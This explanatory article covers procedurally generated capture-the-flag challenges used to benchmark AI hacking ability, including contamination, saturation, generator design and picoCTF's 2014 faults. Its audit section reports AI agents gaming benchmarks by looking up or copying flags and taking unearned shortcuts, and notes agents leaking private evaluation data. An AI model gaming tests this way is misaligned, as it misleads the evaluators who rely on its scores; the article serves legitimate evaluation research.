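# Procedurally generated hacking challenges as tests of AI models

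## Hacking challenges as tests of AI models

Procedurally generated hacking challenges are computer-security exercises that a program produces in large numbers from one design, changing the details each time. Researchers use them to measure how well AI models can hack. Older tests use fixed exercises from public contests. Solutions to many of these are on the internet, so a model may have been trained on them or may look them up during the test. Generated exercises partly avoid this problem but introduce others.

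A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a deliberately vulnerable program or system from which the solver must recover a secret string, the flag, and submit it as proof of the solution. In Jeopardy-style contests, teams choose from a menu of separate challenges worth different numbers of points. In attack-defense contests, teams protect their own systems while breaking into those of other teams. Tests of AI models mostly borrow Jeopardy-style challenges because each one stands alone.

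In *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, Burket, Chapman and colleagues describe a very easy challenge from PicoCTF, a contest for American middle and high school students. The organizers' server adds a flag to the end of "thesecretpassphraseis" and shifts every letter *n* places forward in the alphabet. If the flag is "maple" and *n* is 3, the solver receives "wkhvhfuhwsdvvskudvhlvpdsoh". There are only 26 possible shifts, so the solver can try each one until English appears, then read the flag at the end.

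Most challenges are much harder. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) sorts its challenges into the six usual categories. Cryptography challenges, like the one above, require the solver to undo some encryption. In forensics, the solver recovers hidden data from corrupted files or recorded network traffic. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the solver gives a running program input that makes it grant access it should have refused. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Web challenges involve exploiting flaws in websites, and a miscellaneous category covers the rest, such as mobile apps.

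### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Shao and colleagues built theirs from 200 challenges from New York University's annual security contest. The model sees a challenge's name, its description, the files a contestant would get and the address of any server to attack. The correct flag stays hidden, and a program compares it with whatever the model submits. Much of the appeal is that scoring is automatic and that a model has to carry out a procedure rather than pick from four printed answers. Each challenge is worth between 1 and 500 points, which the contest writers assigned based on their opinion of its difficulty rather than a measurement.

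A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that gives it tools (such as a command line or a program for taking other programs apart), a budget, and a way to submit answers. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The researchers used Inspect, an open-source harness, and allowed each run 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and up to three flag submissions. Because models behave somewhat randomly, the researchers ran every model five times on every version of every challenge. The solve rate is the share of runs that end in a correct flag.

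The fraction of challenges solved can be measured in several ways. Many benchmarks report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has reported pass@12 on its contest challenges, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. If a model solves a challenge with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 20%, pass@1 is 20% and pass@12 is about 93%. Both numbers are correct, but one developer's pass@12 can't be meaningfully compared with another's pass@1.

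A model's success can depend heavily on how much the prompt reveals. Wan (2026) tested three models on the same 30 instances generated by *VAST*, a system that compiles records of known vulnerabilities into test environments. The models had the same 40 turns under each set of instructions. With a bare description of the service under attack, they succeeded in 12 of 90 attempts. When the prompt also explained the sequence of steps that the service expected, they succeeded in 76.

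*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats a score as the joint result of the model, the harness, the budget, the sample of tasks, and what the model had already seen. Publishers usually give the model and the score, but only 13% of the evaluation documents audited in the paper reported the budget.

Developers and governments nonetheless act on such measurements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI based the decision on automated benchmarks and expert assessments, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In the United States, a White House executive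 order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The results are to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers of such models may then give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Inaccurate scores can hold back a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one with weak safeguards.

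### Contamination, lookup and saturation

Angulo and colleagues imagine two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. Contamination gives an AI model the second student's advantage. It is exposure to a test's content or solutions, which raises the model's score without raising its ability. CTF challenges are especially prone to it because players publish "write-ups", step-by-step accounts of how they solved a challenge, which end up in models' training data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of methods, recommends treating a model's score on any public benchmark older than the model as an upper bound on its ability. This is sound advice about memorization, but a poor harness lowers the score, so the bound holds only if the harness drew out what the model could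 do.

Solution lookup occurs when a model finds a published solution during the test, usually through web search, rather than recalling a memorized answer. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, call this cheating and distinguish it from contamination, and they caught an agent (a model working through a harness) copying flags from public pages. Angulo and colleagues count lookup as a type of contamination, but the narrower usage is more useful because the two problems need different remedies. Cutting the network connection prevents lookup but doesn't stop a model from recalling a memorized answer. If a challenge is written after the model's training ended, the model can't have memorized the solution, but it can look it up once somebody posts a write-up. Blocking search may also make a model look weaker than it is, since human contestants routinely search the web for techniques and similar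 cases.

A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between models because they legitimately solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, calls a benchmark saturated when scores approach the maximum possible, which may be below 100% because even a perfect solver can fail a task with a faulty description. Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench, a widely used set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks. According to Epoch AI, this is part of why some observers considered Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equals. The two looked similar on nearly saturated tests, but newer, harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits. Benchmarks now saturate quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning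 in Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years saturate "in months", and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers models that have solved the institute's hardest simulated network.

A score alone doesn't show whether a test is saturated or contaminated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra may have been highly skilled, or it may have read about the flaws. Citing contamination concerns, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. The second test will also become less reliable over time, as newer models are trained on text about its flaws.

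### Templates, instances and families

Lee and colleagues get unseen challenges by entering models in live contests, but the challenges stay unseen only until the contest ends and write-ups appear. A generator can keep producing new ones. It starts from a template, a challenge with slots that a program fills to produce many concrete challenges, called instances. The letter-shift cipher has two slots, one for the flag and one for the shift *n*. One instance uses "maple" with a shift of 3, and another uses "otter" with a shift of 7, so its encrypted text ends in "vaaly". The program fills the slots at random, but a number called the seed determines its random choices, so anyone with the same generator and seed can reproduce the instance. A laboratory can therefore keep its instances secret before a test and let others repeat the test afterwards.

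A family is the set of instances that come from one template or from rewriting one existing challenge. Honarvar and colleagues rewrote challenges by renaming variables in the code, inserting code that never runs, or scrambling the whole file. Each of their families has 24 versions, including the original, and the same attack works on all of them.

Isomorphs are instances of a family that are meant to require the same skill and be equally hard. Honarvar and colleagues' versions are a family but not isomorphs, because the researchers wanted some to be harder than others. The two cipher instances above are isomorphs. But one of the 26 possible shifts leaves every letter unchanged, so a solver who gets that shift receives the flag unencrypted. Something similar happened at PicoCTF in 2014, where one in a hundred instances of a different encryption challenge had an unencrypted message.

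Wan's collection holds 1,387 instances, but they belong to 72 families, or 62 once Wan merges eleven that share a single pattern. A model that has solved one member of a family probably has little left to work out for the others, so the number of independent questions is closer to 62 than to 1,387.

### Three claims for generated challenges

The case for testing models on generated challenges rests on three claims: memorization does little to raise scores, instances are comparable in difficulty, and scores reflect hacking ability. Any of these can be false while the others are true. For example, the letter-shift generator can produce new messages indefinitely, and they are all about equally hard if the shift that leaves the text unchanged is excluded, but a model that solves every one has shown hardly any hacking skill.

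Procedural generation most clearly protects against memorization of the flag itself. A model that remembers "maple" gains nothing when the answer is "otter". Burket and colleagues, who were worried about teenagers passing flags to each other, pointed out that templates do not stop teams from sharing the method, and a write-up in a model's training data can share it too. Some of this is harmless, because knowing general techniques is part of being good at hacking. It becomes a problem when the model has learned to solve one particular template and can do little else. Angulo and colleagues use the term distributional contamination for new items that follow a pattern already in the training data. Wan, too, describes random surface details as a way to reduce contamination, not as proof of its absence, which would require comparisons. Angulo and colleagues ask testers to decide before scoring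 which changes leave the required skill unchanged, and then to report scores on both the original and the changed tasks, with margins of error. A template that no model can have seen would allow a stricter comparison. Fresh instances also do not prevent a model from looking up a published method during the test, so testers have to control network access and read the transcripts.

Comparable difficulty mattered for fairness at PicoCTF because teams competing for prize money got different instances. In model testing, it determines whether scores on different instances can be compared. If one model is tested on this month's instances and its successor on next month's, a five-point rise could come from a better model or from easier instances. To attribute the rise to the model, testers need data on the within-family variance, the spread of difficulty among instances of one family. They can treat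 instances as interchangeable if that spread is small, but if it is large they need calibration, which means estimating the difficulty of questions on a common scale so that scores from different sets can be compared. A generator's author cannot measure the spread or calibrate the instances by inspecting the code, as the stray unencrypted message at PicoCTF suggests.

The claim about hacking ability is the hardest of the three to support. It is a claim of validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a given ability. First, the model must have solved the challenges genuinely. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that success totals do not show which solves were genuine, and proposes checking the record of what the agent did. Second, the challenges must cover the skill, and generating them biases which parts they cover. Burket and colleagues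 observed that a good advanced challenge usually depends on a surprise, such as a rare flaw or an odd combination of flaws, which is hard to duplicate. Templates work best when the solver already knows which attack to use and only has to carry it out. A generated test may therefore be a good measure of how well a model carries out a known attack but a poor measure of how well it discovers one.

Finally, the skill must carry over to real systems. Wan notes that contest tasks often reward solving riddles or guessing hidden addresses, whereas an attacker on a company network would have to reason about permissions across several services. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that current tests reach only "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". Slater has an interest in saying so because his company sells AI-driven attack testing. But the gap is real,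 and generating new instances from the same templates would not narrow it.

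## Evidence that public hacking benchmarks are contaminated

NYU CTF Bench reuses contest challenges from 2017 to 2023, so training data that includes web text from 2024 or later could contain published solutions to many of them. The dates alone don't show that a particular model was trained on those solutions, or that this raised its score. Outside researchers can't search the training data of commercial models, so they have to look for contamination indirectly.

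### Old challenges and live contests

If memorized solutions raise scores on old challenges, models should do worse on challenges that nobody has written up yet. Lee and colleagues tested this by entering AI agents in live contests. They made six agents by combining three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two harnesses for hacking tasks, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each agent attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench and the challenges from five contests in July and August 2025. Agents had three attempts per challenge, each with about $3 of model use, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones.

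Every combination did at least twice as well on the old challenges as on the live ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last, so any contamination didn't change which model looked best. However, few live challenges were solved. The percentages are consistent with a total of 176, of which the best combination solved 17 and three others solved 9 each. All three models are well over a year old, and current ones solve far more.

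The live challenges may simply have been harder. To check, Lee and colleagues compared the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks contests worldwide, gives each event. CTFtime bases them on participation, teams' placings and community votes. The old contests average 31.64 and the live ones 39.64, so the live contests were somewhat harder by this measure. But a weight describes a whole event rather than its individual challenges, and nobody knows how much a difference of eight points should lower an agent's solve rate. The live contests' weights also vary widely. Three are about 24.5, below the average for the old contests, and the other two are 55 and 69.35.

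Results within NYU CTF Bench suggest that difficulty alone could produce a gap of this size. The agents succeeded in 116 of 1,791 attempts (6.5%) on challenges from qualifying rounds and in 42 of 1,233 attempts (3.4%) on challenges from finals. Both sets are old and public, but contamination may still contribute to the difference if fewer players wrote up the finals. The mix of challenge types matters too. The agents solved about 27% of miscellaneous challenges and only 5% of forensics challenges, so a contest with more forensics would lower their average. Lee and colleagues call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right.

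Lee and colleagues also added an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt telling the model to ignore any pre-trained knowledge of the challenge and rely on its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They attribute much of the fall to contamination, but the evidence is weak. A model may be unable to ignore what it has learned. It may also stop using general security knowledge, which a hacking test is supposed to reward. Some of the 14-solve difference could also be chance.

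The experiment with web search is more convincing because it used the same old challenges with and without search, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. Across the three models, D-CIPHER solved 12.59% of the challenges without search and 24.07% with it, a rise of 62 solves. The logs contain 71 cases of solution lookup, enough to account for the whole rise, although the agent would probably have solved some of those challenges anyway. However, the prompt required the agent to begin every challenge with a web search, so the experiment shows how much lookup can add to a score, but not how often models look up solutions when they aren't told to search.

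### Asking for flags from the description alone

Another way to test for memorization is to ask a model for a challenge's flag without giving it what it would need to solve the challenge. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 88 reverse-engineering challenges, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from the NYU collection. The models saw each challenge's description but had no program to analyze and no tools.

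Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 2 of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%). An answer counted as a partial match if it shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each had partial matches on 25.9% of the picoCTF challenges, and OpenAI's Codex model had them on 18.5%. On the NYU challenges, no model gave an exact flag, and the highest rate of partial matches was 3.3%.

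An exact match is strong evidence that the flag was in the training data, because flags are very hard to guess. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its logs of Cybench tests for guesses and found that models guessed often but were never right. Partial matches are much weaker evidence. Contest writers like flags that allude to the challenge, so a flag for a challenge about keys could easily contain the word "keys". Interpreting partial matches would require knowing how many a model gets by chance.

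Even the exact matches provide little evidence of how much memorization raised the score. Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges when it had the programs and tools. If it recalled two of those flags, that would not explain the other 23 solves. The model also may not have relied on a flag it knew, since it may have been able to solve the challenge anyway.

A model's failure to recall flags doesn't rule out contamination either. The model may be unable to reproduce an arbitrary string but still reproduce the method described in a write-up, and this kind of memorization probably helps most. It may also reproduce a memorized solution when given the program itself but not when given only the description.

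Because recall on NYU challenges was near zero, memorized flags probably contributed little to the gap that Lee and colleagues found, though the two papers tested different models and *Reveree* covers only reverse engineering. Remembered methods and differences in difficulty are likelier explanations.

Benkraouda and colleagues also examined what the agents did while looking for a flag. On picoCTF, agents used tools to reveal the structure of the compiled program in only 6% of successful runs, compared with 36% of unsuccessful ones. Models recalling solutions and skipping the analysis would explain this difference, but so could easy challenges, many of which come with source code and don't require taking the program apart. When the researchers renamed or reworded the challenges, the agents still solved most of those they had solved before, which suggests that the models did a good deal of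 genuine analysis.

### Audits of unearned passes

Agents also sometimes pass a benchmark challenge without solving it. Several groups have tried to estimate how often this happens by auditing transcripts, usually by having a language model read each one and people check its findings. Hamin and Edelman published an early audit in November 2025 for CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They searched logs CAISI had already collected for other purposes.

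In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. They gave the models web access and compared three prompts: one with no rule against shortcuts, one with such a rule, and one that added a threat of automatic failure to the rule. They also describe an April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* covers six models on four public benchmarks, including Cybench. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers AISI's own tests, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates for individual models.

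| Audit | Tests | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench, older logs | Unearned passes among all runs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | Cybench | Unearned passes among all passes | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 Cybench challenges, no rule | Unearned passes among all passes | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Same challenges, with a rule | Unearned passes among all passes | 14.7% |
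| Kouremetis and colleagues | Same challenges, rule and threat of failure | Unearned passes among all passes | 5.9% |
| *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* | Four public benchmarks | Recovered flags without supporting evidence | 16.2% |
| AISI | The institute's own tests | Runs with an attempted shortcut, successful or not | 9.1% to 14.1% for four models |

The rates differ partly because the studies divide by different totals. Hamin and Edelman divided by all runs, including failed ones. In runs without a rule, Kouremetis and colleagues found 78 unearned passes, which is 37.1% of the 210 passes but 15.4% of the 506 runs. The 15.4% rate is still about fifty times Hamin and Edelman's, so most of the difference must have other causes.

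The prompt is one factor that affects how often models get unearned passes. In Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment, adding a rule to the prompt cut the share of unearned passes by more than half on the same challenges. They suggest that other evaluators' standard prompts may already discourage shortcuts, which would make the problem look smaller in those audits.

Unearned passes also varied by model. CAISI's logs included older models such as GPT-4o, but only o3 and GPT-5, two of the most recent, had unearned passes on Cybench. However, neither Kouremetis and colleagues nor AISI found a trend of more capable models taking more shortcuts. AISI thinks the details of how developers train a model matter a great deal.

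The auditors also counted different things. CAISI counted only successful shortcuts that a person had confirmed, and it warned that its search could have missed some. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as unearned if the transcript contained any sign of a shortcut, even if the shortcut hadn't supplied the flag. AISI counted attempts, which are most relevant to whether a model follows rules. Its staff manually review the transcripts behind its published scores and know of no successful shortcuts in them, so its rates of 9% to 14% don't measure how inflated those scores are.

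A model that gets an unearned pass may still have been able to earn it. With no rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of Kouremetis and colleagues' 23 challenges, but 11 of those passes were unearned. With a rule, it passed 20 and earned them all, so counting only the eight earned passes from the first run would have badly underestimated its ability. Across all models, the average pass rate without a rule was 41.5% and the average earned pass rate was 26.1%. With a rule, the earned rate rose to 36.0%. The 41.5% therefore overstated what the models could do honestly, but by much less than the first audit alone would suggest. These figures are rough because each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt. The researchers estimate that chance could change a model's result by about four challenges out of 23. They work for Dreadnode, an AI security company whose software ran the tests.

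Few of the unsupported flags in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* are evidence of contamination. The paper examined 1,056 recovered flags and found a demonstrated attack behind 72.9% and verified reasoning behind another 10.9%, which leaves the 16.2% in the table. Only 17 flags, 1.6% of the total, involved recall or external lookup. The unsupported share varied from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small set of challenges, to 31.0% on Cybench. The Cybench figure measures something different from Kouremetis and colleagues' 37.1%, although the two happen to be close.

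Transcript audits can find many cases of lookup, but, like the flag-recall test, they can miss memorized methods. If a model remembers the method from a write-up and then carries out the attack, its transcript may look just like that of a model that worked out the method itself.

Readers of published scores usually can't tell how many passes were earned. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the reports of the seven developers whose models they tested. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) evaluate hacking ability, but none of the four reported auditing those results for unearned passes. Anthropic, for example, had called Cybench saturated because Claude Opus 4.6 had near-100% pass rates. CAISI warns that auditing every transcript by hand can take too long, and that spot checks may miss rare cases.

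### Live contests and unpublished tasks

To test models in live contests, Lee and colleagues enter several agents through one team account. Their software records separately what each agent has solved and sends only the first correct flag for each challenge to the contest's server. This lets each agent attempt every challenge from scratch while adding only one team to the public scoreboard. CTFtime listed 192 online contests in the first eight months of 2025, but Lee and colleagues could confirm CTFd use in only 45 of them. CTFd is the contest platform their software supports.

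The main drawback is that these tests are hard to repeat. A contest often lasts only two days, and Lee and colleagues couldn't run each agent often enough to calculate reliable margins of error. Nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions, because players publish their solutions and some organizers shut down their servers. The agents also shared an account, so the scoreboard shows only their combined results, and outsiders need the researchers' logs to check any one agent's score.

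Scores from different contests are also hard to compare, since one contest may be much harder than the next. An agent's rank among human teams partly corrects for this because all the teams face the same challenges. GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA placed 163rd of 1,059 teams in CubeCTF, 335th of 985 in UIUCTF and 651st of 2,239 in SekaiCTF. But the same rank may mean different things in different contests or years, because the entrants differ, many now use AI, and organizers are changing the rules in response. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams in the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, used AI agents. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) describes a contest that split its scoreboard into AI and no-AI sections and experimented with scoring.

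Contest results also depend on how much work went into the harness. The Decoder's *ai agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a contest between six AI teams and about 150 human teams. One AI team spent some 500 hours building its system, and another spent 17 hours refining prompts for existing tools. Four of the six AI teams solved nearly every challenge, so even a contest with new challenges can be too easy to distinguish the best entrants.

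Researchers can make fairer comparisons if they have access to the whole challenge set. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares human teams in a live contest with 12 combinations of harness and model on the same fresh challenges. This doesn't make the humans' and agents' scores comparable with those from another event.

Unpublished tasks are easier to reuse. An evaluator can give the same tasks to each new model, so a higher score can't come from an easier test. For example, AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four difficulty tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But only people with access to a secret test can repeat it or check it for mistakes.

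Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models in five unpublished software environments. Some contained flaws that the researchers had privately disclosed and that the software's maintainers had not yet fixed, so no model could have read about them in a public advisory. The researchers chose software they knew well, so the results may not apply to software in general. To protect the details, they withheld the test inputs and detailed scoring rules and identified the environments only by labels such as "ENV-A". This secrecy was reasonable, but readers may have to take much on trust because other researchers cannot check the tasks for faults. Public benchmarks do get this scrutiny; Lee and colleagues, for example, flagged 26 challenges in the NYU collection, including some that were unsolvable because essential files were missing.

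Keeping tasks secret doesn't guarantee that models pass them legitimately. Hamin and Edelman's audit found the highest rate of illegitimate passes, 4.8% of runs, in a partly private version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Secret data can also leak, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, according to Heldt and colleagues. A secret test can also become too easy almost immediately. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that this happened to AISI's hardest simulated network.

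Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new tasks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) recommends live or regularly refreshed task sets to counter contamination. Writing each replacement by hand takes specialists' time, and tasks like Heldt and colleagues' also require someone to find new flaws in real software. With a generator, specialists can design a challenge once and produce many instances of it. Publishing the generator would let outsiders check it but also let developers train models on its output.

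## How a challenge generator works

PicoCTF, a school contest, used generated challenges on a large scale in 2014. Burket and colleagues, who ran it, published the design and an account of what went wrong. The contest lasted 12 days and drew 3,185 eligible teams with a total of 9,738 students. Ten of its 66 challenges came from generators.

### The parts of a generator

A generated challenge consisted of a template and two short scripts, a generator and a grader. The template was an ordinary challenge file, such as a web page or a program's source code, with variables in place of the values that would change between instances. The generator took an instance number and a random seed, selected the values and put them into the template, usually by search and replace. The grader checked whether a team's answer was right for that team's instance.

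Both scripts need the correct flag. Most of the ten challenges computed it by hashing the instance number together with a secret specific to the challenge. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string and always gives the same string for the same input, so the generator and the grader could each compute the flag when needed, without looking it up in a database.

At first, the server created a new instance whenever a team unlocked a challenge, so every team had its own. But the server couldn't keep up as more teams played and the challenges became more complex. For the contest, the organizers generated a pool of 100 instances of each challenge in advance and assigned them to teams at random. About 32 eligible teams shared each instance, and any two teams had a 1% chance of getting the same one. The pool also let the organizers withdraw a leaked instance and move its teams to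 another. The system worked best for files that players could download. When a challenge needed a live service for players to attack, staff still had to set it up by hand.

*The Motivation And Design Behind Autogenerated Challenges*, by the security company ForAllSecure, explains how picoCTF's later generator can rebuild instances exactly. All the random choices for an instance depend on a contest-wide secret, the challenge's name and the instance number. Organizers who find a mistake during the contest can correct the template and rebuild every instance without changing its flag. Changing the secret produces a completely new set of instances.

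The company's example is a beginners' binary exploitation challenge with two random values. The first is the length, between 32 and 64, of a buffer, the block of memory that holds the player's input. The second is a four-digit "canary", which the program checks to detect whether input has overflowed the buffer. Together they allow at least 300,000 combinations, but the same attack works on all of them with small adjustments. The number of possible instances is therefore a poor measure of how varied a generated test is.

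### Two faults in picoCTF 2014

In the challenge ZOR, students had to decrypt a message without knowing its key, a number from 0 to 255. The encryption method, XOR, flips the bits of each character wherever the key has a 1. The key 0 has no 1s, so it leaves the message unchanged. One of the 100 instances was generated with this key, and the teams that received it only had to copy the flag out of the message.

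Burket and colleagues noticed the fault by looking at the record of submissions. Teams submitted about ten wrong answers for every right one on the other instances, but on the faulty one, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one. A smaller difference in difficulty would have been much harder to spot, because only 554 teams solved ZOR, or five to six per instance.

The chance of such a fault was about 32%, because a generator that draws 100 keys at random from 256 will pick 0 at least once with probability 1 − (255/256)^100. The letter-shift cipher was at greater risk because it has only 26 possible shifts. On average, about four of its 100 instances would have been unencrypted, although Burket and colleagues report the problem only for ZOR. The fault is easy to prevent. *Automatic Challenge Generation for Teaching Computer Security* (Ladeira and Obelheiro, 2019) describes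 a generator that draws the shift from 1 to 25, which excludes 0.

The second fault was in the grader for Internet Inspection, a web challenge. Students sometimes submit stray spaces or formatting code along with a flag, so the grader's author tried to remove any leftover "<td>", the code for a table cell in a web page. But the Python function used, strip, removes any of those four characters from the ends of the text, in any order. If the correct flag was "kqrad", the grader shortened the team's answer to "kqra" and rejected it. Flags were random, and two of the 26 letters caused the problem, so about one instance in thirteen was impossible to solve. The organizers found the bug about 30 minutes into the contest and quickly fixed it.

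Several instances of each challenge had been solved by hand before the contest. One solution is enough to show that a fixed challenge works, but for a generated challenge it shows only that one instance works. A tester who tries five random instances has a 67% chance of missing a fault that affects one in thirteen, and would need to try 38 for a 95% chance of finding it. With ZOR, a tester who tried five of the 100 instances would miss the faulty one 95% of the time. Even a program that solved all 100 might have missed the fault, because if it worked by trying every key, it would have tried 0 along with the rest and reported a normal solution.

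Burket and colleagues concluded that generated challenges need more than manual testing. A script could have caught the grader's bug by submitting the correct flag for each instance, without solving any of them. The ZOR fault needed a different check, such as searching each encrypted message for its flag. In a test of AI models, a grading bug like this one would make a model look weaker than it is, and an unencrypted message would make it look stronger.

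### What unique flags revealed about copying

Different flags for different instances also let the organizers detect copying. If a team submitted a flag that was wrong for its own instance but right for another, it had probably got the flag from someone else. Of the 127,412 submissions to the ten generated challenges, 1,081 (0.84%) were of this kind. Burket and colleagues then counted repeated attempts by one team on one challenge only once, which left 530 cases involving 460 of the 3,185 teams (about 14%). In 68% of the cases, the team later solved the challenge itself.

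The number of cases of suspected copying varied widely, probably because some flags were easier to pass on. No Comment, whose flags contained a long random string (40 characters in one instance), had three cases, while Substitution, whose flags were the titles of Disney songs, had 165. Substitution's decrypted text had no spaces, so most students typed the title without them. Suspected copiers were four times as likely to include spaces, and Burket and colleagues infer that many had heard the title from another team. But a team guessing a well-known song would also include the spaces, so some of these cases may have been guesses. AI models also guess flags, so benchmark writers have good reason to use long random ones.

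The submissions also revealed two public leaks. Five days into the contest, a player began posting solution videos on YouTube, one of which showed "flag_2238", the flag for one instance of the challenge Javascrypt. From that day, attempts to use it on other instances rose sharply. In the other leak, a student asked for help with Repeated XOR on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and users there posted the decrypted message with its flag. That flag accounted for 47 of the challenge's 56 copying cases. Only 13% of the teams that submitted it went on to solve the challenge.

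A leaked flag also helped the organizers find the team responsible. One flag narrowed the search to about 1% of teams, and flags from two or three challenges usually identified a single team. Most people behind large leaks had made a mistake or misunderstood the rules, and they removed the flags when asked.

The rate of 0.84% covers only copied flags, so it leaves out much of the outside help that teams may have received. Burket and colleagues note that a shared method still works on every instance. A team that followed the YouTube video step by step on its own instance would have submitted its own correct flag and looked honest. Similarly, ForAllSecure notes that when buffer sizes and names change, players probably can't win by pasting in a published exploit, but they can still adapt it. Ladeira and Obelheiro welcome shared methods in a classroom because students learn new techniques from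 each other.

### Changing more than the constants

Burket and colleagues call their ten challenges "templated", meaning that the instances of each one have the same structure but different flags and sometimes different constants, such as an encryption key. In a "synthesized" challenge, the generator changes the problem itself. The organizers built three prototypes of this kind. One produced programs that accept only input meeting certain conditions, which differed between instances. In another, students had to match fragments of machine code with what they do. The third hid files in various types of images.

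They left all three out of the contest because they couldn't be confident that the instances were similarly difficult. A program with a few simple conditions is much easier to work out than one with many complicated conditions. The ten best eligible teams won between $1,000 and $6,000 each, so an easier instance could have helped a team win money. Unequal difficulty does less harm when students are practicing, and a student who has solved one instance can still learn from the next.

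Burket and colleagues expected synthesized challenges to work best for beginners. Their example is Overflow 1, a fixed challenge that tells students which standard attack to use. The organizers thought a generator could vary such a problem without making it much easier or harder, but the contest did not test this prediction.

When a generator changes more of a challenge, a memorized solution should help less, but designers can assume less about how difficult the new version will be. Other designs balance these two effects differently.

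*A Scaffolded, Metamorphic CTF for Reverse Engineering* (Feng, 2015) describes a set of challenges for a university course. Each student gets a unique set of programs, which changes each time the course runs. "Metamorphic" describes malicious software that rewrites its own code as it spreads. Students have to find an input that makes each program print "Good Job", according to the course website, *MetaCTF*. Ladeira and Obelheiro object that one student's programs may be more complex than another's, although all of them test reverse engineering.

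The generator TreasureHunt uses eight techniques suited to beginners, chosen from the 40 most common in 1,250 problems from 84 contests. It can apply one technique to the output of another, for example by encrypting a text and then encoding the result. Every player is supposed to get an equivalent set of problems with different flags and surrounding content.

*Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) describes a generator that varies much more. SecGen builds whole virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, from a library of more than 100 modules. Some modules install ordinary services, such as a web server, and 24 add vulnerabilities. Others generate or encode content such as company names, passwords and flags. A teacher writes a scenario that says what is needed, and SecGen chooses at random among the modules that fit. The default scenario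 requires one flaw that lets an outsider into a user's account and a second that turns this access into full control of the machine. SecGen can also randomize each module's settings and feed one module's output into another, so it might encode a flag in a random way and then hide it behind a random flaw.

Two students may therefore get different operating systems and different kinds of vulnerabilities. Ladeira and Obelheiro argue that this is unfair, since a student with broad knowledge could happen to get problems from the one area they don't know. They were promoting a rival tool, but the objection is reasonable. It also applies to AI models, whose success rates differ between types of challenge. However, two SecGen machines may have little in common, so the solution to one is less likely to reveal how to solve the other.

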